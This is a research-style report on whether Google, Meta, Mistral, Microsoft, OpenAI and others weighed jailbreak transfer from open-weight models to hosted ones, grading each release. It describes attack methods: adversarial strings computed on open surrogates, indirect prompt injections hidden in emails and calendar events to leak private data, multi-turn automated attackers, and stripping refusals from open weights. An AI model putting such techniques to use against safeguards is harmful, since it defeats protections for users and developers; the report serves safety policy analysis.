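Gemini also differs from Gemma in ways that should hinder transfer. Its main versions are probably much larger, and because Google hosts Gemini, it can add filters that an attacker can't test against using a private copy of Gemma. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google wanted outside groups to do most of their testing of the first Gemini with the filters on, to reflect what users would encounter.

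### The Fortune exchange

In *Google unveils new family of open-source AI models called Gemma*, Kahn (2024) wrote that publishing Gemma "may open up new avenues for skilled attackers to overcome Gemini's guardrails too". He noted that researchers at Carnegie Mellon had used open models to find prompts that jailbroke most proprietary ones. He suggested that this might be even easier when the open and closed models share features, as Google said Gemma and Gemini did.

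He then listed the precautions Google described, none of which deals with that problem. Google had filtered personal information out of the training data, which makes Gemma less likely to leak it. It had also red-teamed the models by having people try to get past their guardrails. This shows how well Gemma resists attack, but a model that resists well may be a better surrogate, as the experiments with gpt-oss-120b and Llama suggest. Jeanine Banks, a Google vice president, pointed to licence terms that forbade harmful uses, but these would hardly deter someone planning to attack Gemini.

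Tris Warkentin, a director of product management at Google DeepMind, said that Google had tested Gemma even more extensively than Gemini because people can do more to get around an open model's guardrails. He was referring to Gemma's own guardrails, not to the risk that Gemma would help attackers get around Gemini's.

Kahn recorded no answer from Google about transfer, and the article doesn't make clear whether he asked for one. But two Google managers had spoken to a major business magazine for the article, which spelled out the risk. Google can hardly have been unaware of it when it released Gemma 2, 3 and 4, so ignorance doesn't explain its later silence.

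Warkentin also gave a commercial reason for the launch. Programmers had told Google that they combined cheap open models with expensive proprietary ones, and Google hoped that offering both would bring more of them to its cloud service.

### What Google tested before each release

For the first Gemma, Google ran standard safety benchmarks, red-teamed the models internally and had people compare Gemma's answers to about 400 safety prompts with a Mistral model's. Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), a post from launch day, also describes tests related to weapons, cybersecurity and autonomous replication. Google wrote that it had held Gemma to a higher bar than its proprietary models because fewer safeguards are available for open models.

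The *Gemma* report notes that once weights are published, bad actors can fine-tune the model for malicious purposes, and developers who build on it don't get the filters that surround a hosted model. Google still expected the release to have "a negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio", because people already had access to more capable systems.

This argument about marginal risk works better for Gemma's own abilities than for transfer. If a stronger open model will already write malware, releasing a weaker one adds little risk. But the stronger models came from other companies and didn't share Gemini's origins. They may have been as good as Gemma as surrogates for attacking Gemini, though Google would have needed to test that, and it reported no such test.

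Elsewhere in the report, when discussing whether Gemma repeats its training data, Google noted that new adversarial attacks can bypass a model's alignment. It also listed robustness to adversarial input among the subjects that need more research. It didn't connect either point with Gemini.

Google tested Gemma 2 for dangerous abilities in more detail, and often compared the results with Gemini's. The 27-billion-parameter model solved 34 of 76 challenges in a public set of hacking exercises, while Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62. Neither it nor Gemini completed any of ten tasks that a model would need to copy itself to other machines and keep running. Google again predicted a negligible effect on overall risk because larger open models were available, and added that it had received no reports of malicious use of Gemma. So Google compared the two families' abilities before release, but these comparisons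 didn't test whether an attack on one would work on the other.

Google cut back its testing for Gemma 3. It tested how often the models broke its safety policies and what they knew about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but left out most other tests of dangerous abilities. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* justifies this with the rule of thumb that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often provides enough assurance about less capable ones. The rule makes sense for abilities, because a weaker model is unlikely to do what a stronger one can't. But it gives no assurance about transfer, where attackers develop jailbreaks on the weaker model and use them against the stronger one, because tests of Gemini alone can't show how much easier it becomes to attack once people have Gemma.

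Google wrote that Gemma 4 went through the same safety evaluations as Gemini. It ran them without filters, to test the model itself, and found few policy violations at any model size. In 2024 Google had promised to hold Gemma to a higher safety standard than Gemini, but by 2026 it promised to hold both to the same standard. Gemini's tests have probably become more demanding since 2024, so this needn't mean that Gemma 4 got less scrutiny than the first Gemma.

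With Gemma 4, Google also dropped the prediction of a negligible effect from its report, and said only that it shares models when it is confident that the benefits significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks. It didn't explain the omission. It could have repeated the old argument, since its own table shows seven open models ranked above the best Gemma 4 in a public comparison of chatbots. Google also switched to the Apache 2.0 licence, after feedback from users according to its *Gemma 4* launch post. That licence doesn't forbid harmful uses, so Google gave up one of the precautions it had described to Fortune.

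Google explained the sizes of its Gemma models by the hardware they would run on. It designed the first two models for graphics cards and ordinary processors, and Gemma 3 for phones, laptops and high-end graphics cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* product page describes a similar range, from phones to workstations. A company worried about jailbreak transfer might also publish only small models, so we can't infer Google's reasons from the sizes alone. The technical reports give no reason for the timing of the releases. Google raised the possibility of staggered releases in 2024, but the reports on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 don't describe one.

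### Did Google attack Gemini with anything developed on Gemma?

Google's work on defending Gemini could also contain evidence that it took the risk seriously. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) has sections on automated red teaming and on tests by outside groups. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper by Google DeepMind researchers, covers one kind of attack in much more detail. The researchers hid instructions in emails and calendar events to see whether Gemini would send a user's private data, such as a passport number, to an attacker.

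They developed these attacks on Gemini itself. They assumed an attacker who can see Gemini's answers, and sometimes the probabilities behind them, but who doesn't practise on a related open model. Against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences, at least one of their three main methods succeeded in over 70% of test cases in every setting, and a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to make.

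Even at that price, an attacker might have a use for Gemma. Shi and colleagues assumed that Google wouldn't limit or monitor the attacker's attempts, and some of their attacks took thousands of queries. A private copy of Gemma would be most useful if Google did limit or monitor attempts, which the experiment didn't test.

The paper does test transfer between two generations of Gemini. The team took 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed on Gemini 2.0, where they had succeeded 92% of the time, and tried them on Gemini 2.5, where they succeeded 18% of the time. Google had trained the newer model on attacks of this kind, so the drop reflects that training as well as the differences between the models. When the team attacked Gemini 2.5 directly, its best method succeeded in 53.6% of cases in the email scenario and 94.6% in the calendar scenario. The researchers warned that they would have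 overestimated the new model's robustness if they had used only the old attacks. A company that checks whether Gemma endangers Gemini by replaying a fixed set of attacks could likewise underestimate the risk, because a real attacker would adapt them.

Attacks transferred from the undefended model sometimes beat attacks tailored to a defence, though. The team tested eight defences against three attack methods, using both kinds of attack, and the transferred attacks did better in eight of the 24 combinations. The researchers suspected that some defences make it hard to search for an attack without stopping attacks found elsewhere, and they cited earlier advice to include transferred attacks when testing robustness.

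Gemma does appear in the paper, but in work on defence. Google's researchers tested one defence on Gemma 2 9B because it was cheap to experiment with. An attacker might find a small open model useful for the same reason.

### Independent measurements

There seems to be no published figure for jailbreak transfer from Gemma to Gemini. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) mentions Gemma only as one example of an open model on which attackers could develop prompts to use against larger proprietary models.

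The closest measurements are in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, which tested how well attacks transfer between generations of Gemma. Attacks developed on the other generations drew harmful content from Gemma 1 in 4.7–7.9% of cases and from Gemma 3 in 4.5–6.7%, but from Gemma 4 in only 1.4–2.8%. The Gemma generations probably resemble one another at least as much as they resemble Gemini, so these low rates suggest that a common origin doesn't help attackers much. However, the rates come from a single method of attack, and a method that uses Gemma's weights directly might do better, especially if Gemini was Gemma's teacher model.

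Attackers can also develop their attacks on models other than Gemma. In *Defense-to-Attack* (2025), attack images built on open models unrelated to Gemma helped get harmful answers from Gemini in 36–57% of cases, compared with 5% or fewer for a basic version of the attack. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) found that readable prompts developed on GPT-4 transferred well to Gemini, and attributed this largely to companies training their models on similar data. If almost any language model can serve as a surrogate, Gemma's relationship to Gemini matters less. Google could reasonably discount the risk for this reason, but it hasn't said that it did.

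### Grades for the four generations

Nothing Google has published suggests that the risk of transfer affected the size, timing or form of any release. That silence is more significant than in most cases because Google knew the 2023 study well, as its comment to NTIA shows, and has described its other safety tests of Gemma at length. It may still have discussed or even tested transfer in private.

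| Release | Closest the published documents come to transfer | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2024 | A call for more research on robustness to adversarial input | Not mentioned |
| Gemma 2, 2024 | A comparison of its dangerous abilities with Gemini's | Not mentioned |
| Gemma 3, 2025 | A rule that tests of stronger models give assurance about weaker ones | Not mentioned |
| Gemma 4, 2026 | The use of Gemini's safety evaluations on Gemma | Not mentioned |

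## Did transfer figure in the release choices of Meta, Mistral and other publishers of open weights?

Meta, Mistral and the other main publishers of open weights have explained their release choices by what a model can do, what it costs to train and whom it competes with. None appears to have given jailbreak transfer as a reason to withhold, delay or change a model. Before launch, Microsoft tested Phi-4 (2024) and Meta tested Muse Spark (2026) with attacks carried over from other models. Both were checking whether the new model could withstand such attacks, not whether it would help people attack other models.

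### Llama, 2023 to 2025

Meta gave its first Llama model to researchers and acted on their feedback before it released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed commercial use. Meta told NTIA that for Llama 2 it had examined the risks relevant to its own use cases and matched safeguards to them. An assessment that starts from the company's own uses tends to miss transfer, because the harm comes from attacks on another company's product. Meta also said that outside developers had since reported dozens of bugs and possible improvements, and that it had changed the next generation of models in response.

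Llama 2 came out nine days before the study by Zou and colleagues, so Llama 3, in April 2024, was the first major release for which Meta had time to consider the study. In July, Meta released Llama 3.1, including a version with 405 billion parameters that it presented as the first open model to rival the best closed ones. If Meta was right, this release would give attackers a much stronger surrogate, so this was when transfer most deserved attention.

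*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a technical report from Meta, describes the company's tests. Meta's red-teamers spread harmful requests over several turns, used role play and hypothetical scenarios, and switched between languages. Meta also ran uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. In one, 62 volunteers attempted a simulated cyberattack, first with only the internet and then with Llama as well. In another, small teams planned a chemical or biological attack with or without the model. Meta found no significant uplift in either. These studies measured what Llama adds to a web search, but nobody in them used Llama to jailbreak a more capable hosted model and then asked that model for help.

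In a blog post that accompanied Llama 3.1, quoted by Fortune (2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open source would keep power from concentrating in a small number of companies and let people deploy AI "more evenly and safely across society". On a podcast the same year, he said that it might not be safe to open-source a model after a significant change in capabilities. That exception depends on the model's own capabilities, so it wouldn't apply to a model with unremarkable abilities, even one that was useful for working out attacks on other models.

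Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 in two sizes, Scout and Maverick. It added an automated attacker to its safety testing that holds whole conversations with the model, and again checked whether the model would help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Meta had trained Maverick partly to imitate Behemoth, a much larger, unreleased model that was still in training. If Meta had later sold access to Behemoth, attackers could have practised on Maverick, which was partly distilled from it. The launch announcement discussed Behemoth's benchmark scores and its role in training Maverick but did not mention that possibility.

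Meta had little reason of its own in these years to test whether jailbreaks developed on Llama transferred to closed models. Its assistant, Meta AI, ran on Llama models, so attackers could already download something close to the product. Jailbreaks that did transfer would mostly have harmed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### The models Meta withheld

Meta told NTIA that it had at times decided against releasing tools because the risks were too high. It gave one clear example, Audiobox, a model that generates speech and other sounds and can imitate a voice. Meta published a demonstration and a research paper but limited the model to a small group of researchers, because people could use it to impersonate others and because more safety research was needed.

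Meta's other example is a model that reconstructs what a person is looking at from their brain activity. Meta wrote only that it "similarly" did not open-source the model. The word suggests a concern about abuse, but privacy, research priorities or the model's limited use outside a laboratory could each explain the decision just as well.

In both cases the danger, as far as Meta described it, lies in what someone could do with the model itself. Neither model is a language model that would serve as a surrogate for a chatbot. In the spring of 2024, Meta also gave a business reason for keeping models closed. It cited an estimate that the next generation of language models would cost more than $1 billion to train within a few years, which might lead a developer to decide against publishing at first, or at all. Two years later, Meta launched a major closed language model of its own.

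### Does Meta's risk framework count harm to other companies' safeguards?

In February 2025, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, a set of rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Meta listed specific catastrophes involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, such as an automated break-in at a well-protected company, and rated each model by how much it would help someone cause them. If a model would uniquely enable one of these catastrophes, Meta would rate it "critical" and stop developing it unless the risk could be reduced. If a model would help significantly, Meta would rate it "high" and not release it until safeguards had lowered the risk to "moderate".

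Meta replaced this in April 2026 with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, introduced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new version adds loss of control, where an AI system escapes human oversight. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) shows how the company applies the framework. Meta asks whether public deployment could "materially contribute" to one of the scenarios. If it can't rule that out, it must add safeguards and test them before launch.

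A broad reading of "materially contribute" would cover an open model that helps an attacker jailbreak a more knowledgeable hosted model. But Meta's evaluations would miss this, as OpenAI's would have in 2024, because they measure a single model's knowledge, behaviour and refusals. The biology and chemistry evaluations include questions about laboratory protocols and tasks modelled on the hard steps in making a weapon, and the cybersecurity evaluations include hacking exercises.

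Meta's list of catastrophes also doesn't include a weakened safeguard at another company. Meta would count it only as a step towards a listed catastrophe, and would have to estimate how much easier the release had made that step. The estimate would probably be small for any single release, because so many surrogates exist. Under the 2025 rule for a critical rating, it would be close to zero by definition, since one of dozens of possible surrogates does not uniquely enable anything.

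### Muse Spark: a closed launch and an old attack string

On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the model a clean break from Llama and reported that Zuckerberg had promised new open models in the Muse family.

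Zuckerberg had already written in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Reporting on the launch put more weight on business reasons. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said Meta was investing in the abilities that mattered most for its products. It also recounted critics' allegations that Llama 4's training data contained answers to benchmark questions, and the reorganisation that followed, in which Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang chief AI officer.

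Meta's safety case for the launch concerned biology and chemistry. Before adding safeguards, Meta couldn't rule out from its tests that Muse Spark would help someone make a weapon, so it rated the risk "high". It then trained the model to refuse dangerous topics and set up systems to detect persistent misuse and watch suspicious users over longer periods. Meta judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and put the model into Meta AI. Detection and monitoring work only on a hosted model, so Meta would have had to change this justification to release the weights.

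The jailbreak tests include the closest thing to a test of transfer in Meta's record. Meta assembled 202 harmful requests and put each through a series of increasingly strong attacks, stopping as soon as one worked:

1. The plain request.
2. A set of 23 public attack templates, one of which adds an attack string from Zou and colleagues' method.
3. About 30 simple attacks for each request, half of them based on common strategies and half written by a version of Muse Spark without refusal training.
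4. Sixteen long and elaborate prompts for each request, based on the strategies of expert red-teamers.
5. An AI attacker that converses with the target for up to five turns and learns from its failed attempts.

The string in the second step was not developed on Muse Spark, so Meta was trying a transferred attack on a closed model before launch. The case is therefore graded "tested before release but not decisive". The test was weak, since Luo and Han found that the 2023 method had almost stopped working on recent models, and a public string is the first thing a developer would train against. A more serious attacker would compute new strings on a current open model, which none of the five steps involved. Meta assumed an attacker who sends queries and reads answers but cannot see the model's internal calculations. Surrogates are attractive to such an attacker because they provide that view,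 though only of a related model.

Meta ran the same series of attacks against three competitors, after asking the cloud providers to turn off optional filters and notifying them of the tests. By the end of the series, the attacks had succeeded on 31.7% of requests to Claude Opus 4.6, 37.6% to GPT-5.4, 44.6% to Muse Spark and 81.7% to Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates show how well each model resists attack, but they don't measure transfer, because the attacker in the last step adapted to each target, and a model can have a high rate even if none of the prompts that succeed against it work on the others. Meta could have measured transfer with the same setup by taking the prompts that succeeded against Muse Spark and trying them on the other three models.

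The results led Meta to change the product. The Meta AI assistant was easier to jailbreak than Muse Spark alone because its standing instructions made it more willing to comply. Meta rewrote those instructions before launch, which cut the final success rate of the attacks from 63% to 52%. It also fixed most of the few jailbreaks that outside testers had found. Meta wrote that it was working to improve resistance to multi-turn attacks before offering an API, which lets other companies' software query the model, because automated attacks are much harder through a chat window. Meta made all of these changes in response to attacks made directly on its own system.

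### From the API to open weights in three months

Meta then quickly widened access to Muse Spark, releasing version 1.1 on the public API on 9 July 2026. In its evaluation report, Meta (2026) gave much the same justification as in April: the model crossed the "high risk" threshold before safeguards were applied, and several layers of safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta distilled it from Muse. Zou and colleagues suspected that distillation had helped their attacks transfer, and Angell and colleagues later found that it helped attacks transfer between open models. Meta was selling access to Muse models, so Muse Glimmer was an obvious starting point for anyone trying to jailbreak them. The safety description in Meta's model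 card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, includes "standard alignment" to refuse harmful requests and policies on the risks of agents.

Meta announced on the same day that it would also publish Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg explained the policy in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, where he calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and argues that concentrating superintelligence in a few institutions is itself dangerous. Fortune (2026) described the essay as a case for American open-source AI, with Chinese models from DeepSeek and Moonshot as the competition. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) contrasted Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied the US government for help against rivals that distil their models on a large scale.

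If wide distribution is what makes AI safe, as Zuckerberg argues, then jailbreak transfer matters little in a release decision. He would presumably weigh the harm from an attack that gets past another company's guardrails against the danger of a few companies controlling the technology. His argument could hold despite a good deal of evidence that open models help attackers. It would be weaker if transfer mainly helped the most capable criminals, since they gain more from a leading hosted model than ordinary users gain from an additional open model.

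Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says it gave the model extra safety training because open weights carry their own considerations, and that the model met the thresholds its framework requires for release. The training was meant to make the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails", according to the model card, which Lambert quotes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026). Lambert thinks the model is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with this training added, and that the training lowered its score on a widely used index of model performance by only about one point.

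Meta altered a model because it was going to publish the weights, explaining that users can run the model without filters or monitoring. It's unclear how much the training helps against determined misuse. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, notes that people can sometimes strip the safeguards from an open model in minutes, but argues that developers should install them anyway.

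The extra training that made Muse Spark Open harder to jailbreak may also have made it a better surrogate for developing attacks on other models. Attacks that beat a well-defended model tend to transfer better than attacks that beat a weak one, as the tests on gpt-oss-120b and Claude Opus 4.5 showed. Meta's own models would be the most exposed. The company had released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta would not say whether it would publish that model's weights. If Lambert is right, attackers now have a closely related model, one version older. The launch post for Muse Spark Open reports no test of whether attacks transfer between the two.

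Attackers could also use Muse Spark Open to write attacks on any hosted model. Meta credited the strength of its AI attacker partly to having versions of Muse Spark without refusal training, and outsiders would have something similar if they removed the refusals from the open model. Such attacks aren't strictly transfer, because the open model writes them and need not be vulnerable to them. But they are another harm to other companies' safeguards that a test of the model's own answers would miss.

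The release may still add little risk. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese open models that were already available, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, and about level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Attackers therefore already had capable open models to practise on or to write attacks for them. This argument applies better to attacks on OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models than to attacks on Meta's, because no Chinese model is as closely related to the hosted Muse models as Muse Spark Open is.

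### What Meta still keeps closed

Meta launched a stronger closed series three days before it published Muse Spark Open. It offers the closed models through its API and coding tool, and says they build on larger base models than Muse Spark (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). The difference in size and training should make attacks developed on Muse Spark Open less likely to work on them, though Meta hasn't published figures.

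Wang came closest to giving an explanation. Kitson (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that he said Meta generally doesn't open-source its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. By "security" he may have meant criminals using the model, foreign governments copying it, or attackers studying it to break into Meta's products. Only the last has anything to do with transfer, and even then the target would be a hosted copy of the same model, which is easier to attack this way than a different model. The remark is too vague to change Meta's grade from "not mentioned".

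Commercial motives fit the pattern at least as well. Meta sells access to its best model and gives away one that is good enough to compete with Chinese developers' models. The licence for Muse Spark Open also suggests a commercial motive, since according to Lambert it requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to have a separate agreement with Meta. A company worried mainly about transfer would probably have chosen differently, for example by publishing only models unrelated to its hosted ones or by waiting until it had retired the related hosted models.

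Publishers also faced little outside pressure to consider transfer. MacCarthy wrote in August 2026 that the US government's voluntary review of new models apparently excludes open-weight ones. If so, the government's testers have no chance to ask about transfer before publishers release the models most likely to serve as surrogates.

### Mistral

The French company Mistral released Mistral 7B in September 2023, two months after Zou and colleagues published their study. The model's Apache 2.0 licence places almost no limits on use. In its announcement, Mistral acknowledged that the version tuned for conversation had no moderation mechanism and invited the community to help add guardrails. In the accompanying paper, *Mistral 7B* (2023), the company reported that the model refused all 175 unsafe requests in a test when given a recommended set of instructions. The test used plain requests rather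 than jailbreaks, and anyone running the model can leave the instructions out.

A lightly defended model like Mistral's is probably a poor surrogate for developing attacks on closed models, because even weak attacks can succeed against it. Mistral didn't give this as a reason for its approach.

Since December 2023 Mistral has kept some of its best models on its own servers and those of partners. The first was Mistral Medium, offered only through Mistral's API, and Mistral Large followed in February 2024 alongside a partnership with Microsoft. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, told Le Monde that commercial activity would pay for the costly research behind new models. The company later published the weights of Mistral Large 2 under a licence for research and non-commercial use, while Mistral Medium 3, in 2025, was available only as a hosted model or by arrangement with business customers.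 Price and customers seem to explain these choices better than risk does, because Mistral has at times published a large model and sold a mid-sized one, whereas a rule based on danger would normally keep the most capable models closed and publish the rest.

In October 2026 Mistral announced Mistral Large 4, which Kitson describes as a trillion-parameter model meant to challenge Chinese dominance among open models. Lambert observed on 17 October that Mistral had not yet released the weights, and that Meta had published a stronger model in the meantime. A developer could use such a delay to test whether jailbreaks transfer to closed models, but a company facing competition has other reasons to announce a model early.

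Mistral has responded to at least one published set of adversarial tests. In May 2025 the security company Enkrypt AI reported that two of Mistral's Pixtral models, which accept images as well as text, were about 60 times more likely than GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce material on the sexual exploitation of children. Mistral replied that it had a zero-tolerance policy on child safety, was working with the child-protection group Thorn, and would study the results. The testers had attacked Pixtral itself, so neither they nor Mistral had reason to discuss whether the same prompts would work on other models.

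### Microsoft tested transfer, in one direction

Among publishers of open weights, Microsoft came closest to deliberately testing transfer. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company's red team attacked Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, with jailbreaks, encoded prompts, multi-turn conversations and adversarial strings. The team also used Zou and colleagues' method to compute strings on Phi-3-medium, an earlier open model from the same family, but these did not transfer to Phi-4.

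This test was better than Meta's because the team computed new strings on a closely related model instead of reusing an old one. Microsoft reported the result in one sentence, without a success rate or the number of strings. The low rates of transfer between generations of Gemma make the finding plausible. Microsoft later published the weights and did not link any decision to the test.

The test addressed the risk that attackers would use Phi-3 against Phi-4. Phi-4 could also have helped attackers against a hosted model, most obviously GPT-4, since Microsoft wrote that earlier Phi models had largely distilled GPT-4's abilities and described GPT-4 as Phi-4's teacher too. In 2023, Zou and colleagues had proposed a test on distilled copies. Microsoft was well placed to run it, with a family of partial copies, a red team and access to GPT-4 through its partnership with OpenAI, but it reported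 no such experiment.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, Nvidia and xAI

Chinese developers have published more on jailbreaks than their reputation suggests, mostly about jailbreaks of the models they are releasing. DeepSeek released R1, its first widely used reasoning model, in January 2025. The fuller paper published in Nature that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, acknowledges that people can jailbreak the model into giving dangerous instructions and that further training can undo its protections. DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate, comparable to GPT-4o's, and better with an external filter. Because the paper appeared eight months after the release, it is little evidence of what the company considered beforehand.

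DeepSeek also hosts R1, so attackers can practise on an exact copy of the model behind the service, though not on its filter. The same is often true of other developers who publish their best model and sell access to it. They seem to accept this risk as part of the business, and attackers gain little from practising this way when they can remove the refusals from their own copy.

Alibaba publishes most Qwen models but has kept several of its largest, sold under the name Max, on its servers. For the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), it gave its models, GPT-4 and Mistral's Mixtral the same prompts, which tend to cause jailbreaks, in several languages and compared their refusals. It did not develop attacks on one model to try on another. The later finding that an open Qwen model makes a better-than-random surrogate for the hosted Qwen-VL-Max gives Alibaba a concrete reason to test whether attacks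 transfer from its open models to its closed ones.

Moonshot tested Kimi K2 in 2025 with an open-source red-teaming tool. Its report, *Kimi K2*, compares the model with other open models and lists attacks that used encoded prompts, automated jailbreaks that improve over repeated tries, and conversations that escalate gradually. Zhipu's report on GLM-4.5, from the same summer, relies on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, which measures whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour but not whether it resists an attacker.

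Nvidia's model card for Nemotron-4 340B (2024) describes three kinds of adversarial testing: a set of safety prompts, human red-teaming, and an automated scanner called garak, which looks for common weaknesses. Nvidia makes most of its money from selling chips, and it benefits when people run open models, so it has less to lose than other companies if attacks transfer to a hosted chatbot.

Elon Musk's xAI has mostly published models after moving on from them. In March 2024 it released Grok-1 as a raw base model, not tuned for conversation. A model with no refusal training gives an attacker few refusals to practise against, so Grok-1 was unlikely to be much use as a surrogate. Grok 2.5 followed in August 2025. Musk called it the company's best model of 2024 and said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. Publishing only older models reduces the risk to the current one, since attacks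 tend to weaken from one generation to the next, but Musk did not connect the timetable with security.

### Releases and grades

Meta and Microsoft describe their adversarial testing at length, so if they don't mention transfer, that is stronger evidence that it played no part in their release decisions than the same omission by xAI, which released Grok-1 with almost no discussion of safety.

| Developer | Release | Stated grounds on risk | Grade on transfer |
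|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2, 2023 | Red-teaming, and the benefits of outside scrutiny | Not mentioned |
| Meta | Llama 3 and 3.1, 2024 | No significant uplift for cyberattacks or weapons | Not mentioned |
| Meta | Llama 4, 2025 | Red-teaming, and tests for the same severe risks | Not mentioned |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 (closed) | Safeguards lower a "high" risk in biology and chemistry | Tested before release but not decisive |
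| Meta | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Extra safety training, and framework thresholds met | Not mentioned |
| Meta | Muse Wonder, October 2026 (closed) | General policy of keeping the most advanced models closed for "security and performance" | Not mentioned |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B, 2023 | Guardrails left to users and the community | Not mentioned |
| Mistral | Mistral Large, 2024 (closed) | None; sales pay for research | Not mentioned |
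| Microsoft | Phi-4, 2024 | Red-teaming and further safety training | Tested before release but not decisive |
| DeepSeek | R1, 2025 | Moderate safety, better with a filter (published after release) | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba | Qwen2, 2024 | Refusal rates on prompts prone to jailbreaks | Not mentioned |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, 2025 | Red-teaming alongside other open models | Not mentioned |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.5, 2025 | Score on a test of safety knowledge | Not mentioned |
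| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B, 2024 | Automated scanning and human red-teaming | Not mentioned |
| xAI | Grok-1, 2024 | None | Not mentioned |

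## Did transfer delay or change OpenAI's open-weight models?

OpenAI postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss twice in the summer of 2025, the second time to run more safety tests. The tests it described at launch measured how dangerous the model could become if someone trained it to do harm. OpenAI described no test of whether jailbreaks found on gpt-oss would also work on its hosted models, and it didn't cite transfer in the launch documents as a reason for the delay or for any change to the model. Outside researchers have since found that some of these jailbreaks work on the hosted models.

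### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI first held back a language model on safety grounds in February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company announced the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and said it would publish only a much smaller version. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, such as fake news articles, impersonations and phishing emails.

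OpenAI then published larger versions, with 345 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. It called this a staged release and wanted to give people time to study each version before the next. In May it noted that many others could already train a model of that size, an early use of the marginal-risk argument. In August it said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change the plan. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey, people rated the credibility of the largest model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the previous version.

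Jailbreak transfer can't have played a part in these decisions. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word, so the model had no refusals to get around, and the company didn't yet sell a language model that a jailbreak could transfer to. It did face a related problem when it published a detector alongside the final release. The detector recognised GPT-2's text about 95% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that adversaries could use it to learn how to evade detection, but published it anyway to help other researchers.

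In June 2020, OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 only through an API. It gave three reasons: sales would help pay for research, the models were too large for most organisations to run, and the company could respond to misuse by cutting off access, which it can't do once it has published the weights (OpenAI, 2020). The API was also a hosted product that a later open model might help people attack.

### The delays of 2025

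Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in March 2025 that the company would publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. He postponed the release in June because the research team had done "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'*. This first delay had no stated connection with safety.

On 11 July, a few days before the new launch date, Altman postponed the model again. In a post reproduced by Gizmodo, he wrote that "we need time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". He added that OpenAI couldn't pull the weights back once they were out, and that the company was new to this and wanted to get it right. Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, also said "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely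 over safety concerns* (2025).

Neither man said which areas were high-risk. Their point about permanence would apply to transfer, since OpenAI can't withdraw a surrogate, but it also applies to every other danger of open weights. The tests OpenAI later published, which cover biology and cybersecurity, are a better guide to what Altman meant.

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models* linked the launch to competition from China and quoted Altman's hope that the world would build on open AI developed in the United States. Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025) stressed that the company was still keeping its most valuable technology private.

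It's unclear how much of the testing took place during the delay. OpenAI first tried its method on o4-mini, a hosted model, and showed the results to outside reviewers. It then ran experiments on gpt-oss-120b that took account of their advice. One reviewer was METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, which would fit into the three and a half weeks between Altman's post and the launch. OpenAI also added Moonshot's Kimi K2 to its comparisons partway through. Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, so at least that comparison must date from around the time of the delay.

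### How OpenAI tested for malicious fine-tuning

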